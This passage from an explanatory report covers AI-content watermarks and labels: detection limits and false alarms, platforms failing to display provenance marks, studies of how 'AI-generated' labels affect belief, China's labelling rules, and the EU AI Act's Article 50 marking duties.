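Even a genuine watermark is limited evidence of authorship. Claude's translations carry its watermark because Claude chooses every word, even though the ideas are someone else's. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in a person's essay, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected. A missing watermark also doesn't show that a person wrote the text. For six older Claude models, Anthropic warns that changing the temperature or another token-sampling setting can make the watermark unreliable.

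False alarms matter most when AI text is rare. Suppose a teacher tests 1,000 essays of 400 tokens, and AI wrote 10 of them. The detector finds 9 or 10 of those and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so about half of the flagged essays were written by people. OpenAI says it does not offer the detector to the public because of the risk of both false alarms and missed AI text.

The main problem that sources and confidence levels share with provenance marks is loss in copying. A source line or a confidence bubble can disappear when text is copied, just as metadata and separate scope lines can. Accuracy is easier to ensure for provenance marks. A chatbot's software can attach a true one without judging anything, because the chatbot produced the text, but it can't determine in the same way whether section 14 supports "60 days".

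### Platforms often drop the marks

A provenance mark helps ordinary readers only if the platform where they see the content preserves and displays the mark. Two tests in October 2025 found that platforms usually didn't. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on major platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. The *Washington Post* uploaded a fake video that carried Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to see the notice.

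These tests covered images and videos, for which the technology works best. They are also more than a year old, and the platforms have had new legal reasons to improve since then. Still, many of the companies had promised to label AI content and received files that contained the metadata.

Markers on AI text can fail in the same way. A company can make its model write accurate confidence levels, but it doesn't control the search engine, customer-service window or social network that later displays the answer. An audit of markers should therefore test what appears on the reader's screen as well as the model's original output.

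Readers can't see text watermarks or, in most cases, test for them. Anthropic offers detection only in a private preview, to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and fact-checkers and to selected businesses. OpenAI lets approved researchers and expert organisations apply for access. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this pattern "Machine-Only Transparency". A provider can comply fully while the person who receives the content learns nothing from the watermark. This failure differs from formal compliance with a false marker because the watermark is accurate but the information doesn't reach the reader.

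### What an "AI-generated" label does to belief

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered both the perceived accuracy of headlines and people's willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. A "false" label had about three times the effect.

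People reacted this way partly because they assumed that AI had written the whole article without human supervision. When the researchers explained that AI had played a smaller part, the effect shrank or disappeared. A label can therefore be accurate and still mislead readers about how much the AI did. Google's AI Overviews and a reporter's spellchecker both involve AI, but they give readers very different reasons for caution.

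A label on persuasive text may change readers' beliefs about the author without changing their beliefs about the subject. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message on a policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the message persuaded all three groups about equally.

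The two results are compatible, because a reader who sees only a headline may use the label as evidence about accuracy, while a reader who has the whole argument can judge its reasons. Labels may also affect what people choose to read. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, quotes the researcher Walter Pasquarelli on evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something.

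An AI label is a blanket notice, like the one New York proposed, so its effects shouldn't carry over to a calibrated confidence level or a specific citation. A marker that never varies, such as a constant "60%", would probably have effects similar to the label's.

### China's labelling rules

China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. When the rules require a visible label, text must carry a notice at its beginning, its end or a suitable point in between. Providers must also put a hidden label in file metadata, with information about the provider and the content. No one may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels.

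Platforms have duties of their own. They must check uploaded files for metadata and then label the post according to what they find:

| Evidence | Label on the post |
|---|---|
| The metadata identifies the content as AI-generated | AI-generated |
| No metadata, but the user declares that AI made it | Possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects signs of AI generation | Suspected AI-generated |

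This design would suit AI answers because each label reflects a kind of evidence. A chatbot could use separate labels for claims that a checker has compared with section 14, claims for which the system has only found a page, and claims that come from the model's weights. Software could base these labels on its log, so they wouldn't depend on the model's assessment of itself.

A provider may supply content without a visible label at a user's request, if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it and the provider keeps records for at least six months. Someone who wants to pass AI text off as their own can therefore get it without the visible label, although the records may later help to identify them.

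### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission says that providers, which build generative AI systems, must mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format. Deployers, which use these systems, must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, people must also be able to learn that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

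Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That deadline has passed, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on the day, so the marking duty now covers older systems too. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. OpenAI chose to watermark eligible ChatGPT text only in the EU, and it leaves the feature off for developers everywhere unless they turn it on.

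A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. According to the European Commission, it had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, and 103 of them had signed the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signatories can use the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that signing doesn't guarantee compliance and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

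The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Garina reports that no single technique meets all four requirements, so the Code encourages companies to combine several. No widely accepted benchmarks exist yet, and companies will at first rely largely on their own tests. A rule on confidence levels would have the same weakness if vendors tested their own models' calibration.

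The Code asks providers to make detection available, but according to the law firm PLMJ, it restricts less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. A similar restriction on citations would defeat their purpose, because the tenant has to be able to open them.

Unlike China's rules, Article 50 generally doesn't treat a platform as a deployer if it only hosts other people's AI content, according to the draft guidelines that Garina describes. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives the largest platforms and search engines duties concerning deepfakes. But the AI Act gives an ordinary host no general duty to display the marks in files it receives, and the guidelines only encourage people who share content to preserve the marks.

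The Act's exemption for published text comes closest to Wikipedia's approach. A newspaper that uses AI to write about notice periods doesn't need a visible label if a person has reviewed the article and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, adds that signatories must have policies for this review and that media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. The exemption gives publishers a reason to have a person review AI text before readers see it. But the reviewer may not open section 41 and find the rule on stairwell lighting, because that depends on how the newspaper checks its articles.
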